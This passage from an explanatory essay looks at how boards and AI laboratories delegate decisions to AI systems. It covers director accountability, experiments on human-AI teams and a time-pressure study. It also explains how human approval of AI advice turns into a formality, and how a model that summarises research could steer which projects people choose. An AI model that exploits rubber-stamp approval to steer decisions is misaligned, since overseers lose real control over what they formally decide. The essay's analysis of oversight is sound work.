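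Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they have chosen carefully. Its wording refers to reliance on a "person", so it is unclear how far the protection covers a report written by software.

Who must answer for a decision is a separate question from who would make it better. A pension fund's trustees can leave the choice of every share to an index fund and still answer for choosing that fund. Directors could likewise delegate a decision to an AI system and answer for which system they picked, what limits they set and whether they monitored it. *Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that people's work in strategy will become more like this, and calls for rules on when they can override a system.

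Accountability can also make decisions worse. Suppose a director would be fired for a bold choice that failed, but not for a failed choice that followed the system's advice. The director has a reason to follow the advice even when it looks wrong. If shareholders instead blame directors for trusting a machine, directors may reject good advice. Holding someone accountable improves a decision only if that person can influence it and the penalty depends on how carefully they acted.

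### Keeping a person in charge

The usual compromise is to let the AI system recommend and a person decide. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* supports this with the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computers reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov decided it was a false alarm, partly because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

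Petrov helped because he used information that the system didn't take into account. The article warns, however, that this is a single case. People remember the officer who was right to overrule a machine, but few would hear of a manager who overruled one and missed a good acquisition.

Results from experiments are less favorable. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which mostly tested older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. The table shows how much better or worse people working with AI did, in standard deviations.

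| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| With people alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people, but on average it would have been better to use whichever of the two was stronger and leave the other out.

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended on which side was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used equally accurate AI in two tasks:

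| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who knew birds could probably tell when the AI was wrong. Those judging hotel reviews were nearly guessing and couldn't spot its errors, so some of their corrections replaced right answers with wrong ones. If this holds for boards, keeping a person in charge improves accuracy mainly where that person already judges better than the AI.

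The newer analysis has weaknesses. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The negative figure comes from only the 171 of 1,955 results that included a test of the AI working alone. The same team produced both analyses, although the two share almost no studies.

Most of these experiments also tested only one way of working together. In over 95 per cent of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies may have differed in other ways too. For market entry, software might forecast demand while directors decide how much risk to take.

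People may also need practice with feedback to learn when to trust an AI system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better when participants found out the right answers. When the AI explained its advice, the combination beat both people alone and AI alone if participants got feedback, but did worse than the better of the two if they didn't. These comparisons are between studies, so feedback may not be the cause. Still, boards get very little feedback on strategic decisions, and a well-written explanation may make them more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

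### AI advice under time pressure

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice on a task closer to strategy. In the study, 348 people with experience of strategic decisions watched videos from two startups raising money on Kickstarter and predicted which would do better. The startup selling a water filter bottle succeeded, while the one selling a device for charging and storing things at a power socket failed. Some participants could ask a GPT-4o chatbot, and some had only three minutes to evaluate each startup. The table shows how many chose correctly.

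| | Without chatbot | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Time limit | 54% | 65% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. When participants had enough time, the chatbot raised the number of topics they considered from about 4 to 9 of a possible 20. They paid more attention to matters such as costs and competition, which people often overlook. But they also considered each topic in less detail, felt more overloaded and felt less ownership of their analysis. Participants with both a chatbot and a time limit felt the most time pressure.

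The chatbot in the study may still have been useful. Under time pressure, its users did 10.5 percentage points better, but the groups of 105 and 71 people were too small to detect a real difference of that size reliably. That would take about 340 people in each group. All the participants also judged the same two startups, and another pair might have given a different result. The researchers had told the chatbot to use only information from the videos, and an adviser that could look up competitors might have helped more. They also didn't report how well the chatbot would have chosen alone.

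### How approval becomes a formality

Economists distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. A board that keeps formal authority can still lose real authority to an AI system. This is more likely when directors are overloaded, when a decision is urgent, or when the system has much more information than they do.

Even conscientious directors can end up approving whatever an AI system recommends. Suppose the system makes 100 recommendations, of which 95 are good and 5 are bad. A careful director catches three of the bad ones but also rejects five good ones. Counting the two bad ones that got through, the director has made seven mistakes. Approving everything would have led to only five and taken no time, so a director under pressure has good reason to stop checking.

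Whether it is worth checking an AI's recommendations depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a bad recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, approving everything results in a loss of 50 units, while checking results in a loss of 25. A human veto can therefore be valuable for large acquisitions even if most vetoes are mistaken. For daily prices, a veto would probably do more harm than good.

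A board can make its approval a better check on the system by writing down its own estimate before it sees the system's, which makes its errors more independent of the system's. It can also ask which options the system rejected, and occasionally include a deliberately flawed proposal to see whether anyone notices. These steps take time, which reduces the savings that made AI attractive.

### Who decides in AI laboratories

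AI companies now face this question in their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans supervise this work. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that "people still set our research priorities".

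Both companies are reporting on their own work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

This division of work fits the delegation ladder fairly well. A researcher can often tell within hours or days whether a program runs or an experiment improved a model, and can repeat an experiment that went wrong. Choosing which line of research to fund for the next two years has the features of a strategic decision, and at OpenAI people still make that choice. Skyfall AI also left the direction of its companies to their owner.

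The companies' figures don't show how independent the human decisions are. If Claude runs a quarter of the research and summarises what looks promising, it may also influence which projects people choose next. To find out, a laboratory could record how often its leaders chose projects the AI system had advised against, and how those projects turned out.
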